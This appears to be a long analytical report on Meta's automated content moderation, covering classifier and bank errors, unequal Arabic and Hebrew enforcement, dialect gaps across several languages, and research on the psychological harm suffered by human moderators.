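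The problem extends beyond images. In June 2025 the Oversight Board's *Symbols Adopted by Dangerous Organizations* considered Meta's lists of symbols that hate groups use. Listing a symbol affects how reviewers treat every post that shows it, so a wrong listing can also repeat one mistake across many posts. Meta had three lists and had not completed a systematic audit of two of them. The Board asked for a system, modelled on the one Meta had built after the cartoon case, that would automatically warn when a symbol seemed to be causing many wrongful removals. A year later, Meta was still assessing whether this was feasible.

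### A classifier's mistake about breast cancer

The Board had already dealt with a mistake made by a classifier rather than a human reviewer. In October 2020 a user in Brazil posted a pink image to Instagram with eight photographs of breast cancer symptoms, five of which showed nipples. A nudity classifier removed the post, although the rules expressly allowed nudity for breast cancer awareness. Facebook restored it in December, after the Board took the case. By then the October awareness campaign it was meant for had ended (the Oversight Board's *Case Decision 2020-004-IG-UA*).

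Facebook asked the Board to judge only the outcome, saying it did not matter whether software or a person had removed the post. The Board disagreed, and the method does affect how the mistake can be fixed. Staff can fix an image bank by deleting one entry, but a classifier has no such entry and will probably make similar mistakes on similar pictures. Engineers have to change the model or send doubtful cases to people.

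The Board thought the software had failed to recognize the words "Breast Cancer" in Portuguese. Meta's *Case on breast cancer symptoms and nudity* gives a different explanation. People who post pornography sometimes add those words to evade detection, so the company could not allow every post that mentions breast cancer. Genuine awareness posts were also rare compared with forbidden nudity, so the classifier had few examples to learn from.

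Both could be partly right, because the words can be a reason to have a person review a post even if they are a poor reason to approve it. The repair worked roughly this way. From July 2021, Instagram's software relied more on text to detect a breast cancer context. According to Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer*, over 30 days in early 2023 the change helped send reviewers 2,500 posts that the software would previously have removed. Meta does not say how many the reviewers approved, so 2,500 is an upper limit on the wrongful removals prevented.

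The Board also told Facebook to keep checking a representative sample of automated removals. It recalled that advice when a similar post came before it in *Breast Self Exam* (2024). Sampling works much better for this kind of mistake, which is spread over thousands of different pictures, than for a single bad entry in a bank.

### When an appeal reaches nobody

Both users appealed. The cartoon's owner at least got a new decision, while the Board worried that nobody may have looked at the breast cancer appeal. The Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024) describes a case in which no person reviewed the appeal. During the war in Gaza in 2023, Meta lowered the thresholds at which classifiers removed posts from the region. Software then removed a video of the aftermath of a strike at Al-Shifa Hospital and rejected the owner's appeal, both on the basis of a classifier's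 score. An appeal adds nothing if it relies on the same score as the first decision, because the mistakes in the two decisions are then almost perfectly correlated.

A human reviewer can have the same problem. The Board recommended that Meta stop reviewers from hearing appeals against their own decisions, without closing more appeals automatically as a result. Meta responded to the recommendation in January 2026 and is assessing whether it can make this change.

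Appeals can also supply information that the first decision lacked. At the Board's suggestion, Meta let people explain why they had posted something. In February 2024 it received more than seven million appeals against hate speech removals, and eight in ten of those appealing gave a reason. A third of these said the post was a joke, and a fifth said it was meant to raise awareness. Some of them will have been lying, but a reviewer who knows the claim can look for signs that it is true.

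### Why platforms keep matching banks

Platforms have publicly acknowledged matching known images of child sexual abuse on a large scale since 2009, according to Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation*. For this material, platforms want one decision to be copied to every match. If reviewers judged 1,000 copies of an abuse image separately and missed 2%, 20 copies would stay online, and people would have to look at the image 1,000 times. With a bank, two or three people look at it and software removes the other copies within moments. The Board accepted in 2021 that child abuse images and intimate images shared without consent may need swift automatic removal, provided there are audits and appeals to a person.

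Companies use the same technique against terrorist material. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil liberties group, noted in its comment on the cartoon case that Meta takes part in a fingerprint database shared by several companies (CDT (2022)). Sharing means that each company doesn't have to find the same video itself, but a wrong entry could cause mistakes at more than one of them. Image matching works best on pictures that no caption could make acceptable. Terrorist footage is harder to ban outright because a news report may use the same pictures as a propaganda post.

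Leaving an image out of a bank can do as much damage as adding one by mistake. In the Oversight Board's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024), a user reported an AI-made nude image resembling an Indian public figure. Meta automatically closed the report after 48 hours without review, then automatically closed the appeal. It removed the image and added it to a bank only after the Board took the case. Meta had already banked a similar image of an American public figure because of press coverage. Someone who gets no press coverage would have to find and report every copy.

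### The Board on newer AI

The Board's general view in 2024 was that platforms cannot detect violations at their scale without automation, but that software amplifies human error and often fails on unusual posts where context matters most. It wanted users to know whether software had made a decision, and independent researchers to have enough data to check the software's accuracy. It also warned that automated penalties can accumulate quickly and disable an account. In June 2026 the Board criticized Meta's account bans for lacking due process (Perez, 2026, *Meta's Oversight Board says account bans lack due process, transparency*).

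The Board based these positions on cases it chose because they raised important problems, so the cases show how moderation can fail but not how often it does. The Board's positions have changed little as the software has improved. When Meta announced in March 2026 that it would use more advanced AI models for moderation, the Board's co-chairs welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals and less harm to reviewers, but still asked for regular audits and independent oversight (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*).

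By October the Board had early, confidential access to Meta's new system and was inviting public comments on how to audit such systems and when they should pass cases to people (Oversight Board, *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation*, 2026). A useful test would be to give a model many versions of the same permitted post, each worded or cropped differently. If the model removes nearly all of them, engineers have found a repeated mistake that a random sample of its decisions might well have missed.

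## Unequal errors in Arabic and Hebrew on Facebook in May 2021

An overall error rate can also hide mistakes that fall mainly on speakers of one language. In May 2021, during fighting between Israel and Hamas, civil society groups wrote to Meta about restrictions on Palestinian speech and a rise in antisemitic posts. The Oversight Board later called for an independent review of whether Arabic and Hebrew moderation was biased, and Meta commissioned one from BSR, a sustainable business consultancy. *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta’s Impacts in Israel and Palestine* (Allison-Hope, Vaughan and Andersen, 2022) reported more wrongful removals in Arabic and more missed violations in Hebrew.

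### What BSR could measure

BSR worked on the review from September 2021 to April 2022. It interviewed Meta staff and people affected by the company's decisions, studied internal documents and data on review jobs in both languages, and examined individual removals and account restrictions. The review covered Instagram and WhatsApp as well as Facebook.

BSR's report contains no error rates. Meta estimated how common violations were in whole language markets, such as Arabic, but not in individual countries, so BSR had no "ground truth" for how much Meta should have removed in Israel and Palestine. BSR also judged Meta's data not good enough to publish in detail, and warned that its own findings were not an audit.

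After adjusting for the number of speakers of each language, BSR found that Meta wrongly removed more content per user in Arabic than in Hebrew. Arabic speakers may have posted more about the conflict, software may have checked more of their posts, or each check may have been less accurate. The review doesn't show how much each of these contributed. The Hebrew finding, about missed violations, is weaker still because Meta didn't measure them and BSR relied on documents and interviews. Meta made both kinds of mistake in both languages. For example, it wrongly restricted some Israeli accounts and left up some incitement against Israelis.

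BSR found no sign that Meta or individual employees intended to treat anyone worse. It called the result unintentional bias, meaning that neutral-looking policies and processes affected some people differently. In a joint statement published by Human Rights Watch (2022), rights groups welcomed the review but called Meta's censorship of Palestinians "constant and deliberate". Staff interviews are a poor way to rule out intent, but the causes BSR identified could have produced the same pattern without it.

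### One language with a classifier and one without

In May 2021 Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. An invented example shows how this difference alone can produce both findings. Suppose people write 100,000 posts in each of two languages, and 1,000 posts in each language break the rules. In the language with a classifier, the classifier and reviewers together remove 80% of the violations and 1% of the permitted posts. In the other, Meta depends on users' reports and removes 30% of the violations and 0.1% of the permitted posts.

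| | With a classifier | Without a classifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Violations removed | 800 | 300 |
| Violations missed | 200 | 700 |
| Permitted posts removed | 990 | 99 |

Although the rules and the users' behaviour are the same in both languages, speakers of the first language lose ten times as many permitted posts, and people attacked in the second language see three and a half times as many violations stay up.

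The lack of a Hebrew classifier also put more pressure on Hebrew-speaking reviewers, and Meta had lost some of them, both employees and contractors, in the weeks before the crisis. On peak days, cases rose to as many as ten times the usual number, and Meta had too few reviewers in both languages. Lacking a classifier can also make it harder to build one, because reviewers then label fewer posts that could be used to train it.

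Some of the difference came from Meta's rules, so better software would not have eliminated it. Meta's policy on dangerous organizations drew on American terrorism designations, which focus disproportionately on Muslim individuals and groups. Hamas was on the list and also governed Gaza. The policy had no exception for praising a listed group's work in government, so a Palestinian could break the rule by praising a local official. The policy also carried especially heavy penalties, so Palestinians faced harsher consequences from both correct and mistaken removals.

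### From a misread post to a training label

BSR suspected that Meta was sending Arabic posts to reviewers who did not understand the dialect, but listed this only as a possible cause for Meta to investigate. Some support comes from MPR News' *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021), which reports, based on leaked company documents, that both Facebook's software and its moderators struggled with spoken Arabic dialects. Hebrew was easier to review because it is more standardized and most of its speakers live in Israel, so a reviewer would usually know both the language and the context.

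If a reviewer from another Arab country mistook a harmless Palestinian phrase for praise of a terrorist group and removed the post, the author also got a strike, which could make the whole account harder to find or push its posts lower in the feed. Meta told users when it limited searches for their accounts, but not when it reduced the visibility of their posts. The strike stayed unless the author appealed and won. A journalist could therefore lose readers during a war because of one earlier mistake by a reviewer, without knowing why.

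Reviewers' decisions also become training labels. BSR thought the Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic, partly because the dialect is less common and partly because the labels repeated reviewers' mistakes. If reviewers misread the phrase 30% of the time, a classifier trained on their decisions may give posts containing it a score of about 30%. The software would not act on these posts at a threshold of 80%, but at 25% it would act on all of them, including those that most reviewers would have read correctly.

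Later checks may not catch the mistake, because a second reviewer or an auditor who does not know the dialect may misread the phrase too. Their errors are correlated, like those of the two reviewers who were supposed to check the Colombian cartoon.

A separate mistake bypassed both the classifiers and the reviewers. An employee in Meta's outsourced services was copying terms from an updated US Treasury list, which included the Al Aqsa Brigade, an armed group. The employee added #AlAqsa to a list of blocked hashtags, and posts with the hashtag disappeared from search results. Many of these posts were about the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of Islam's holiest sites, which Israeli police had entered on 7 May. People reported the block on 11 May, and Meta explained it the next day. An ordinary appeal would not have helped, because the posts had not been removed.

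### Repairs after the review

In its response to BSR's 21 recommendations, Meta (2022) said it had launched a Hebrew classifier and now required its own expert teams to approve any keyword that a contractor suggested blocking. A year later, Meta (2023) said it knew of no further mistakes like the #AlAqsa block.

Dialect routing, which means sending a post to a reviewer who knows its dialect, took much longer. Meta studied two years of data and concluded that routing would make moderation of the most serious Arabic content more precise. It also decided to add software that identifies a post's dialect. This software helps Meta find the right reviewer but doesn't determine whether the post breaks a rule. It improves the hostile speech classifier only later, if the reviewer supplies better labels.

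Meta (2024) reported that routing was still unfinished in September 2024. The company launched it that November, three and a half years after the crisis. In its final update, Meta (2025) said it expected fewer errors as a result, but gave no figures from before or after the launch. It counted 16 recommendations as fully implemented, including four that it says it had carried out before the review. It also abandoned work on measuring hate speech by target, such as antisemitic or Islamophobic posts, because of limited resources. Without that measurement, Meta cannot tell whether it misses more attacks on one group than on another.

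### Lower thresholds in October 2023

The changes were incomplete when Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. Hateful comments surged on Instagram, and Meta made its filters stricter. Meta normally hid a comment when its software was 80% certain that the comment broke the rules. It lowered this threshold to 40% across much of the Middle East, and then to 25% for the Palestinian territories alone. *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* (2023), a *Wall Street Journal* article by Schechner, Horwitz and a colleague, reported these figures and the internal argument that followed. Senator Warren's office repeated the figures in a letter to Meta that December.

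If the scores were accurate probabilities, the 80% threshold would make sense for a company that considered hiding a harmless comment four times as bad as leaving up a hateful one. The 25% threshold would make sense if the company considered leaving up the hateful comment three times as bad as hiding the harmless one, and the 40% threshold if it considered it one and a half times as bad. Meta was therefore willing to hide more harmless comments from Palestinians than from their neighbours to stop the same number of hateful ones.

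Meta said, according to Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*, that more Palestinian comments broke the rules and that the lower threshold brought results into line with other regions. More violations alone would not justify a lower threshold, because accurate software would score more comments highly and hide them at 40% anyway. A lower threshold makes more sense if the software underrated hateful comments in Palestinian Arabic, a dialect that the newspaper said Meta's tools struggled with. It would then catch some of the hateful comments the software had missed, but it would also hide harmless ones, including any with phrases that reviewers had often misread.

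The Oversight Board confirmed part of this account. Meta told the Board that it had lowered the thresholds for removing content under its policies on graphic violence, hate speech, incitement, and bullying and harassment. The change applied to posts from Israel and Gaza in every language. The Board gave no percentages and did not mention a separate threshold for Palestinians, so the 25% figure comes only from the newspaper's reporting, although Meta's spokesperson defended the difference rather than denying it. Meta may also have used separate settings for removing posts and for hiding comments.

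A rule that applies in every language still has unequal effects if the software enforcing it works in only some of them. According to the Middle East Institute, Meta admitted internally soon after the attack that it was not using its Hebrew hostile speech classifier on Instagram comments because it had too little data. Lowering a classifier's threshold has no effect on comments the classifier doesn't check. Meta had listed the Hebrew classifier as complete a month earlier, and the digital rights group 7amleh had asked for data on how accurately it detected hate speech.

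Meta avoided one mistake from 2021 by withholding the strikes that would normally follow automatic removals based on its matching banks, which limited the damage to people's accounts. But the thresholds were still below their earlier levels on 11 December, according to the Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital*. Meta said it would give no further updates on that case because the Board had made no recommendations (PBS's *Meta's Oversight Board reversed initial decisions to remove 2 videos*).

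### Moderators outside their own dialect

Research in North Africa gives more direct evidence about dialects than BSR had. *Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media* (Elswah, 2024), written for the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), examines the moderation of Arabic from Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia. Elswah interviewed six current or former moderators, six people who had worked on policy, safety or research at large platforms, and two digital rights advocates. She also surveyed 111 users, held five focus groups and met language-technology researchers.

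Moderators for TikTok and Meta said the posts they received could come from any Arab country. The same word can mean a bottle of water in Algeria and a pumpkin in Tunisia, and people often mix Arabic with French or write it in Latin letters and numerals. One moderator thought most mistakes came from not understanding the language. A TikTok moderator reviewed about 170 videos a day, with 20 seconds to a minute for each. Moderators sometimes sped videos up to save time, which makes an unfamiliar dialect harder to follow.

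TikTok had different rules for different parts of the Arab world, while Meta applied mostly the same rules everywhere. Moderators at both companies struggled with dialects, so regional rules did not ensure that they understood what people were saying. TikTok's moderators also had to remember how the rules differed, for example that a woman in short sleeves was unacceptable in the Gulf but not in Tunisia.

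Language researchers told Elswah that companies also hired annotators who did not speak Maghrebi dialects to label training data, which made the labels inconsistent. Content creators had noticed that Instagram instantly hid comments containing "Allah Akbar" ("God is the greatest"), which people use in prayer and to express joy as well as in terrorist contexts. One researcher guessed that nobody on the team training the model had known enough to object.

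Some users now evade the classifier by removing the dots from Arabic letters or replacing letters with numbers. If many people do this, the training data will contain fewer ordinary examples of harmless speech in their dialect, which could make the classifier worse. Retraining on the altered spellings may help the classifier recognize them, but users can then invent new ones.

### Four languages compared

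CDT did similar studies of Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua. *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025) compared all four, using interviews, focus groups and a survey of 562 frequent social media users between April 2024 and March 2025. The respondent numbers in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| Language | Countries surveyed | Respondents | Had content removed or restricted |
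| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tamil | India, Sri Lanka | 147 | 58% |
| Quechua | Peru, Ecuador, Bolivia | 161 | 42% |
| Maghrebi Arabic | Morocco, Algeria, Tunisia | 111 | 41% |
| Kiswahili | Kenya, Tanzania | 143 | 22% |

These figures include correct removals, and people who post more have more chances to lose content, so the figures are not error rates. About two thirds of the Tamil speakers who had lost content thought the platform wanted to silence their opinions, while one of the main reasons Kiswahili speakers gave was that they had broken a rule. Neither group could see how the platform had reached its decision, so the survey is better evidence of how much people distrust platforms than of how often platforms are wrong.

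The interviews are more useful for understanding how mistakes happen. In all four regions, companies often asked moderators from one country to cover its neighbours. Some moderators received English posts from anywhere in the world because they knew basic English. Former moderators of Quechua content struggled to apply rules translated from English into Spanish. Platforms often left Quechua unmoderated, so some users posted in it instead of Spanish. This gap resembles the missed violations in Hebrew in 2021. These Quechua speakers took advantage of it, but it would also leave them just as exposed to abuse in their own language.

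JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform, gives moderators posts in their native language. Elswah and colleagues report that its users are largely satisfied, but the researchers doubt whether this approach would work at a much larger scale. Meta's routing of posts by dialect could partly test this, but only if the company publishes the results.

### What covering a language means

Newer AI may remove some of these problems. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) states that its more advanced systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before, and understand regional slang and code words. With a model that reads many languages, Meta would not need a separate Hebrew classifier, and the model could be available as soon as a crisis begins. Even an imperfect model would be an improvement if it understood most of a Moroccan post that would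 otherwise go to a reviewer who doesn't know the dialect. Elswah and colleagues cite research showing that language models do poorly in languages with little training data, but that research dates from 2023 and is weak evidence about current models.

Still, software covered Arabic in 2021, and Arabic speakers suffered more wrongful removals than Hebrew speakers. Adding a language to a moderation system lets the software find more violations, but can also lead it to remove more permitted posts. The 98% figure also counts people rather than languages or dialects, so someone who speaks both Quechua and Spanish may count as covered because of Spanish alone. If six billion people are online, the remaining 2% is 120 million.

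Meta says it tests models against its most experienced reviewers before using them. This is a good test if those reviewers know the dialect, but if they don't, a model could agree with them because it has learned the same mistakes.

Meta's 2026 announcement gives no accuracy figures by language, and an overall figure would reveal little about errors in any one language. Suppose 2% of removals are of posts in one dialect and half of those are wrong, while 91% of other removals are correct. Just above 90% of all removals would still be correct, about what Meta has reported for Facebook.

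Native speakers of each dialect who judge posts without seeing the software's decision would provide better evidence. Checking removals this way requires only a fairly small sample. If 90% of 400 sampled removals are correct, the margin of error is about three percentage points. Missed violations are harder to measure because violations are rare. If 0.3% of posts break the rules, a random sample of 10,000 contains about 30 violations, and software that caught 24 of them could have a true recall from about 63% to 90%. Meta could narrow this range by sampling more heavily from posts with high scores and correcting for the uneven sampling. It would also need results at the thresholds it uses in a crisis, since a model that works well at an 80% threshold may remove many harmless posts at 25%.

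All of this requires people who know the language, even if software makes every routine decision. Meta has sometimes had very few such people. A consultancy Meta hired to study the 2018 anti-Muslim riots in Sri Lanka found that Facebook had only "two resource persons" to review posts in Sinhala, the country's main language, according to APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*.

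## Moderators in Nairobi and the clinical evidence of psychological harm

A reviewer who knows the local dialect is less likely to misread a post, but during a war that reviewer may have to watch violence against people from home. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) describes a moderator called Wabe (not his real name) who saw his friends' faces in the content he reviewed a few weeks into the job. Wabe worked for Sama, a San Francisco company with a large office in Nairobi that handled most of Facebook's moderation for Africa.

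Former moderators in Nairobi have gone to court over the harm they say the work did to them. Their accounts show how bad the work can be, but not how often it makes people ill. Psychologists have tried to measure how often this happens, mostly with questionnaires and small samples.

### The Nairobi cases

Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* reports that thirty former moderators are suing for 3.6 billion Kenyan shillings, an average of 120 million each. One of them, known only by the code name MAE, accuses Meta and Sama's Kenyan company of abuse, intimidation and dismissing anyone who did not obey. Nabiswa's *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour* reports that more than 100 former workers are seeking accountability for what they call exploitative conditions.

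The evidence in the Nairobi litigation includes medical reports that diagnose post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) in many moderators. A clinician's diagnosis is better evidence about one person than a questionnaire score. But clinicians prepared these reports for a lawsuit, so they examined people who had decided to sue and who stood to gain from a diagnosis. Even if every diagnosis is correct, the reports could give a misleading idea of the job's average effect. For example, if 80 of 100 claimants had PTSD, but they came from a workforce of 400 in which nobody else had it, the rate among all moderators would be 20%.

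News reports revealed in 2023 that Sama's staff also labelled abusive text for OpenAI, which needed the labels to train a safety classifier. These workers had to read descriptions of abuse, though they did not decide what stayed on a social network.

Some workers have published their own research through the Data Workers' Inquiry, a project that lets them choose the questions instead of answering those of a lawyer, journalist or employer. Fasica Berhane Gebrekidan, a former Facebook moderator in Nairobi, wrote for it about mental illness and drug dependency among African moderators. These accounts, like most interviews with moderators, come from people who were willing to speak.

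In April 2026 Sama announced layoffs after a contract with Meta ended and it failed to keep the work (Capital FM, *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit*, 2026). By November the company was liquidating its assets. *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026), which drew on a letter to Sama's creditors, reports that the company blamed lawsuits. Within days, Meta faced renewed pressure over the moderators' mental health (Ngugi, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*, 2026). A company in liquidation may have little left to pay damages, so it now matters more to the claimants whether Meta is liable for people who worked for its contractor.

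### When watching counts as trauma

American psychiatrists diagnose PTSD using a manual called the DSM-5, which requires a qualifying traumatic event. Seeing something terrible on a screen normally does not qualify, but repeated or extreme exposure to disturbing details of traumatic events does if it is part of someone's job, even when it comes through video or pictures. A moderator who reviews child abuse videos can therefore meet the requirement, while a user who comes across one cannot.

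A PTSD diagnosis also requires lasting symptoms, such as intrusive memories, avoidance of reminders and constant alertness, that cause real difficulty. Most people who go through a potentially traumatic event never develop PTSD.

Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues (2024), in *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation*, describe a 35-year-old woman with no psychiatric history who came to their clinic in Barcelona after five years as a moderator. Her work had exposed her to content showing sexual assault and child abuse. For a year she had had panic attacks every day, along with nightmares, intrusive images and an intense fear for her son's safety. Therapy and an antidepressant helped only partly. Her symptoms closely matched what she had watched, which makes the job a plausible cause, but a single case can't show how common such harm is.

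### Questionnaires and interviews

Psychologists at the University of Washington have made the most thorough attempt to find out in *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025), which studied two samples between June 2021 and August 2024. Microsoft paid for the research, though the paper states that the company had no role in the design, analysis or dissemination.

In the larger sample, 166 moderators recruited through contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines filled in a survey. They were 28 on average and spent about three hours a day on potentially distressing material. Two thirds had reviewed content involving physical or sexual abuse of children.

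The other sample came from the Seattle area and included 19 moderators. For comparison, the researchers recruited 26 people who did technology support or data labelling and did not expect to see distressing material. The two groups were similar in age, income and working hours. Besides the questionnaires, everyone had a diagnostic interview at the start, and most had a second three months later. The interviewers were doctoral trainees in clinical psychology, and licensed psychologists reviewed their ratings every week.

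| | International moderators (166) | US moderators (19) | US comparison group (26) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probable PTSD, questionnaire | 25.9% | 26.3% | 15.4% |
| Probable depression, questionnaire | 48.5% | 42.1% | 30.8% |
| Moderate or severe physical symptoms, such as headaches | 68.7% | 89.5% | 50.0% |
| Hazardous drinking, questionnaire | 18.3% | 10.5% | 38.5% |
| Current PTSD, interview | no interviews | 1 person | nobody |
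| Current mood disorder, interview | no interviews | 3 people | nobody |
| Past major depression, interview | no interviews | 11 people | 7 people |

"Probable" means that someone scored above a cut-off on a questionnaire. Like a classifier's threshold, a cut-off produces some false positives. The questionnaire flagged five of the 19 American moderators for PTSD, while interviewers diagnosed one. If interviews confirmed the same share of the 43 international moderators flagged, about nine of the 166 would have PTSD, or 5%. That is a rough guess from a tiny sample, and the international moderators earned far less and may have had less support. Still, 26% probably overestimates the share who would receive a diagnosis.

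In the international sample, 25.9% of people probably had PTSD. Gauthier and colleagues write at one point that about half did, but that figure, 47.8%, covers only the 90 people who reported a qualifying trauma.

The American groups differed most strikingly in how severe interviewers rated their PTSD symptoms. Moderators averaged 5.6 on a scale that runs to 80, compared with 0.04 in the comparison group. This difference of 1.5 standard deviations is very large by the standards of psychology, though both averages are far below clinical levels.

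Much of this difference probably comes from how the researchers scored the interviews. The comparison group's average of 0.04 among 26 people means one person scored 1 and everyone else scored 0. Interviewers rated symptoms only in people with a qualifying trauma, and they counted one such person in this group, although about two thirds of the group had reported a trauma on the questionnaire. The interviewers seem to have counted mainly trauma from work. If so, the other 25 people scored 0 because there was nothing to rate. The interviews show that moderators had some symptoms tied to what they reviewed, but not that they had far more PTSD symptoms overall. The groups did not differ significantly on the questionnaire.

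The finding on mood disorders is also fragile. Three moderators had one and nobody in the comparison group did, which the paper describes as moderators being eight times as likely to have one. If mood disorders were unrelated to moderation work, all three cases among the 45 participants would still be moderators about 7% of the time. Three months later, the groups no longer differed significantly on any measure of depression.

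More of the moderators had been depressed in the past. This could mean that moderating causes depression, or that people who have been depressed are more likely to take the job. The researchers did not assess any moderators before they started the job, and say their results do not show that the work causes illness.

The researchers compare the moderators' depression rates with international surveys in which 2% to 10% of people had major depression in a given year. The contrast looks smaller against the Seattle comparison group, where 31% of people scored above the cut-off even though they did not moderate anything. Some of the excess among moderators probably has other causes, such as the questionnaire itself, the pandemic or the ordinary stress of technology jobs. Hazardous drinking was more common in the comparison group than among the moderators. This doesn't contradict the accounts of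 drug dependency from Nairobi, because we can't infer much about a workforce in Kenya from well-paid workers in Seattle.

### How much depends on exposure

If disturbing material causes the harm, people who see more of it should have worse symptoms. Gauthier and colleagues found no significant relationship in either sample between symptoms and the hours a day spent on distressing content. Other things predicted symptoms better:

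- People who often had negative thoughts about themselves and their future had more severe PTSD and depression. This was the strongest predictor, and in the American sample it also predicted symptoms three months later.
- General stress over the past month went with more severe depression in both samples. So did avoidant coping, which includes denial and using alcohol or drugs to get through.
- Moderators who thought their workplace cared little about wellness had worse depression, though not worse PTSD.
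- In the international sample, distress about the worst intrusive memory went with both conditions. The number of intrusive memories did not.

The researchers therefore argue that risk depends on more than exposure, and that employers should change how they organize the work as well as limit how much distressing material each person sees.

The study provides limited evidence about the effect of hours because few participants had very high exposure. Most spent about four hours a day or less on distressing content, possibly because employers capped it. In the international sample, each extra hour a day was associated with 0.64 more points on the PTSD questionnaire (95% interval −0.64 to 1.91). The study can't rule out the top of that interval, where going from two hours a day to eight would add about 11 points. A score of 27.5 is enough for probable PTSD. The researchers suggest that exposure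 might matter more at longer hours.

Negative thoughts also predict depression partly because they are a symptom of it, so someone who agrees with "I'm a loser" on one questionnaire will tend to score highly on another that asks about depression. Even the three-month results don't show that the thoughts came before the illness, because the analysis did not adjust for how ill participants were at the start. Teaching moderators to challenge such thoughts may well help anyway, as it does in ordinary treatment for depression.

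International moderators who had talked about their job with fewer people had worse PTSD and depression, which fits what moderators have said about secrecy. Non-disclosure agreements might contribute to this by cutting people off from support, although feeling ill may also lead people to talk less.

Two surveys from Middlesex University did find a relationship between exposure and psychological harm. Spence and colleagues first surveyed 167 moderators anonymously online, but could not tell who had seen the invitation or whether every respondent was a moderator. For *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (2025), Spence and DeMarco then surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at an international company that works for the entertainment industry.

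| | Anonymous online survey | Survey at one company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 167 | 160 |
| Response rate | unknown | about 80% |
| Average time in the job | 52 months | 21 months |
| Moderate to severe distress | 34.6% | 24.4% |
| Score associated with clinical depression | 47.6% | 33.8% |
| Low wellbeing | 27.4% | 28.8% |

Gauthier and colleagues put the share with clinical distress in the anonymous survey at 53%, probably because they used a lower cut-off on the same scale. Distress was less common in the company survey, which could be because people in distress were more likely to answer an anonymous invitation. But the company survey's participants had also been in the job for less than half as long, lived mostly in Asia rather than Europe, and may have had an easier workload. The company survey had a high response rate, but it left out everyone who had quit.

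In the company survey, moderators who saw distressing content every day scored 4.5 points higher on a 40-point distress scale than those who saw it weekly or monthly, and 4.7 points higher than those who saw it less often. The two less exposed groups therefore differed by only 0.2 points. Distress seems to rise mainly with daily exposure rather than steadily with frequency, although Spence and DeMarco call this a dose–response effect.

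The wording of their question may explain some of the difference from the American research. They asked how often people saw content they found distressing, and someone who is already unwell may find more content distressing. The University of Washington team asked about hours of *potentially* distressing content, which depends less on a person's state of mind. A better study would use the platform's records of what each moderator reviewed and assess people before they started the job.

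### Changing what moderators see

Employers can try to make each item less upsetting. At the University of Texas at Austin, Das, Dang and Lease tested this by blurring images (*Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*, 2020). They hired people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to classify images as sexual, graphic or safe. Each person judged nine images in one of six designs. One design showed the images normally and two blurred them permanently. The other three blurred them strongly but let people reveal the picture with a slider, by clicking on small areas or by moving the mouse over them.

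Strong permanent blurring cut accuracy by about 27 percentage points. With the mouse-over design, people were about as accurate as with normal images and took no longer. The design also reduced emotional exhaustion, with 18% of people who used it thinking the work would leave them emotionally drained, compared with 40% of those who saw normal images. Clicking to reveal the picture did not help, and more than half of that group expected to feel drained.

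Participants were guessing how they would feel if the task were their job, after spending about a quarter of an hour on it and the survey. Their overall balance of positive and negative feelings did not differ significantly between designs. An earlier test at Google, which Das and colleagues describe, used real moderators and real review queues. Showing images in black and white improved the moderators' mood, but blurring the images irritated them. Blurring is inexpensive and probably harmless if moderators can remove it easily, but it is still unknown whether it prevents illness.

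Text is harder to soften because the harm comes from its meaning. Park and colleagues, at the South Korean university KAIST, built a tool called HateBuffer that hides the targeted group's name and replaces offensive phrases with milder ones written by a language model. They divided 80 participants, 11 of whom had some moderation experience, into four groups of 20. The first group saw 100 Korean comments unchanged, the second saw them with the targets hidden, the third saw them with softened wording, and the fourth saw both changes and could click to reveal the original.

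All three versions of the tool made hateful comments seem less severe, with average ratings of about 3.6 out of 5, compared with 3.9 without it. But participants felt no better. Their mood fell by 8 to 11 points on a 48-point scale in every group, and fatigue rose with or without the tool. Even so, 75% of those who saw softened wording thought the tool had protected their mental wellbeing. With only 20 people in each group and one short session, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, but it does show that employers shouldn't judge such tools by asking moderators whether they help.

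Accuracy stayed about the same. Recall was highest in the group that could reveal the original, at 71% compared with 62% for unchanged comments, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Reviewing 100 comments took 26 minutes with softened wording instead of 18, so 1,500 comments would take about six and a half hours instead of four and a half. Under a fixed quota, moderators would have to give up break time for any protection the softened wording provided.

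The tool's task was also easier in the experiment than it would be on a real platform. People had already marked the offensive phrases in the comments, and two researchers chose the best replacements. A platform's software would have to find the phrases itself, and a moderator who saw a softened version of a threat might leave the threat up.

### The resilience programme

The outsourcing firm TaskUs runs regular sessions during paid hours intended to train moderators to cope. They cover subjects such as calming the nervous system, teamwork and imagination, and about 80% to 90% of staff attend. Savio, Balammal and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators*, followed 311 moderators who had access to the sessions. The researchers all work for TaskUs, though they did not run the sessions.

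The 18 months often given as the study's length is the period over which the company ran its surveys. The researchers compared people in their first three months, after five to ten months, and after 11 to 16 months. Only 131 of the 311 people had results for the last of these periods.

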